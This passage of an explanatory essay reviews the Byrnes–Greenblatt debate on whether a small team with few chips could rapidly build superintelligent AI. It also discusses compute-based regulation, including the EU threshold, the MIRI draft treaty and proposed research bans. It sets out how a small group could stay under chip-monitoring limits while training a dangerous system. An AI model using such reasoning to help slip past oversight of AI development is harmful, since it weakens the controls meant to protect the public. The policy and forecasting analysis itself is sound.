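Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects that early versions of any new method will be inefficient and that companies with large data centers will get them working first. He thinks somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card is enough. He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. Thirty pages could explain most of how a modern language model works, but developing the methods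 behind it took many years.

Byrnes and Greenblatt draw different lessons from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes takes it as evidence that reaching the level of a skilled human is most of the work. Greenblatt estimates that going from there to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching that level. If a team with ten chips reached the skilled-human level in two weeks, it would need between fourteen months and eleven years to do the rest on the same chips. A company with 3,000 chips could do it in two weeks.

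Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps right away, so the brain's method should consist of many pieces, perhaps twenty, that are each useful. Researchers should therefore get gradually better systems as they find the pieces. Someone else replied that inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a fair defense of Byrnes if researchers copy the brain, but a weaker one if they reach the method by improving their own programs.

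Byrnes's estimate of compute is harder to defend. One commenter allowed one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. That comes to 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s, Nvidia's 2022 data-center chip. A computer may not need to store every connection, but Byrnes leaves the argument for his much lower figure to another essay.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He thinks the huge investment in AI since 2008 should halve the odds anyone gives to Yudkowsky's old view, which would lower a 50% probability to 33% and a 90% probability to 82%.

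### What would settle it

Byrnes's view is hard to test because it predicts that the decisive method will look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds. Years without a small-team breakthrough therefore count only weakly against him. A brain-like program that needed few chips and quickly overtook language models at real intellectual work would be strong evidence in his favor. If a brain-like program instead first appeared in a weak, expensive form and took a large company several years to improve, Greenblatt would have been right.

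The first premise is easier to check. Byrnes expected language models to remain tools like search engines and programming software, and thought imitation would naturally limit them to what people already know. His example of an idea that might be simple in hindsight but take a very long time to find was the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

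The proof is substantial evidence that language models aren't limited to existing knowledge, though it doesn't prove that they can do everything. Byrnes's test of general ability was to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A commenter pointed out that hardly any humans can do that either. But if language models are now good enough to help find the next method, the companies that can run the most of them have a better chance of finding it than fifteen people with ten chips.

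### Limits on chips and on research

If Byrnes is right, regulating AI by training compute, the usual method, will miss the dangerous projects. His training run would use a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, 500 times as much. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method was known.

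Some proposals have therefore set much lower limits. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested that nobody should have more than eight of the best graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. That November, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement with these limits:

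| What the draft covers | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed under supervision |
| Groups of connected chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Monitored |
| Research toward superintelligence | None | Restricted, whatever its scale |

Even these limits could miss a small group. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. Ten of them, roughly what Byrnes expects a research group to use, could finish his training run in a little over three weeks at full speed. The MIRI draft would require the run to be supervised, but the group would have too few chips to be monitored. Ten chips would exceed Yudkowsky and Soares's limit, but a group with eight would stay under it and need only another week. Both proposals therefore also restrict research, because if a method needs little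 enough computing power, it can be stopped only before people know how it works.

Byrnes thinks such restrictions have almost no chance. The people he worries about experiment with toy models and post the results online, and he calls regulating that "a hell of an ask". He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were later struck down as unconstitutional. He also fears that campaigns against language models will help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, since those researchers can say they dislike language models too. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, replied that the group opposes more capable AI of every kind.

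The low chip limits would also apply to a lot of ordinary science. Eight H100s fit in one standard server, and many university laboratories own more than that. The thresholds would have to keep falling, too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train would take 10^22 a little over four years later. Yudkowsky had already called for a ceiling on training compute that moves down as algorithms improve, in *Time* in March 2023.

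Another objection is that limits on compute could speed up the discovery of a method that needs little of it. One commenter told Byrnes that researchers who can't use bigger computers have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need them. The LessWrong reviewer of the 2008 debate had noticed the same tension in Yudkowsky's position, since anyone who thinks algorithms are the key to AGI should worry about pushing everyone to work on them. The ban on research is meant to deal with this, so a government that adopted only the chip limits could make the problem worse.

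Greenblatt's 3% isn't enough to decide how low the limits should be, because it applies only if the large companies carry on. If governments stopped them, a small group would no longer have to beat a better-funded rival. It would have many more years to look for a method that runs on a few chips, and would be more likely to build a superintelligence first.
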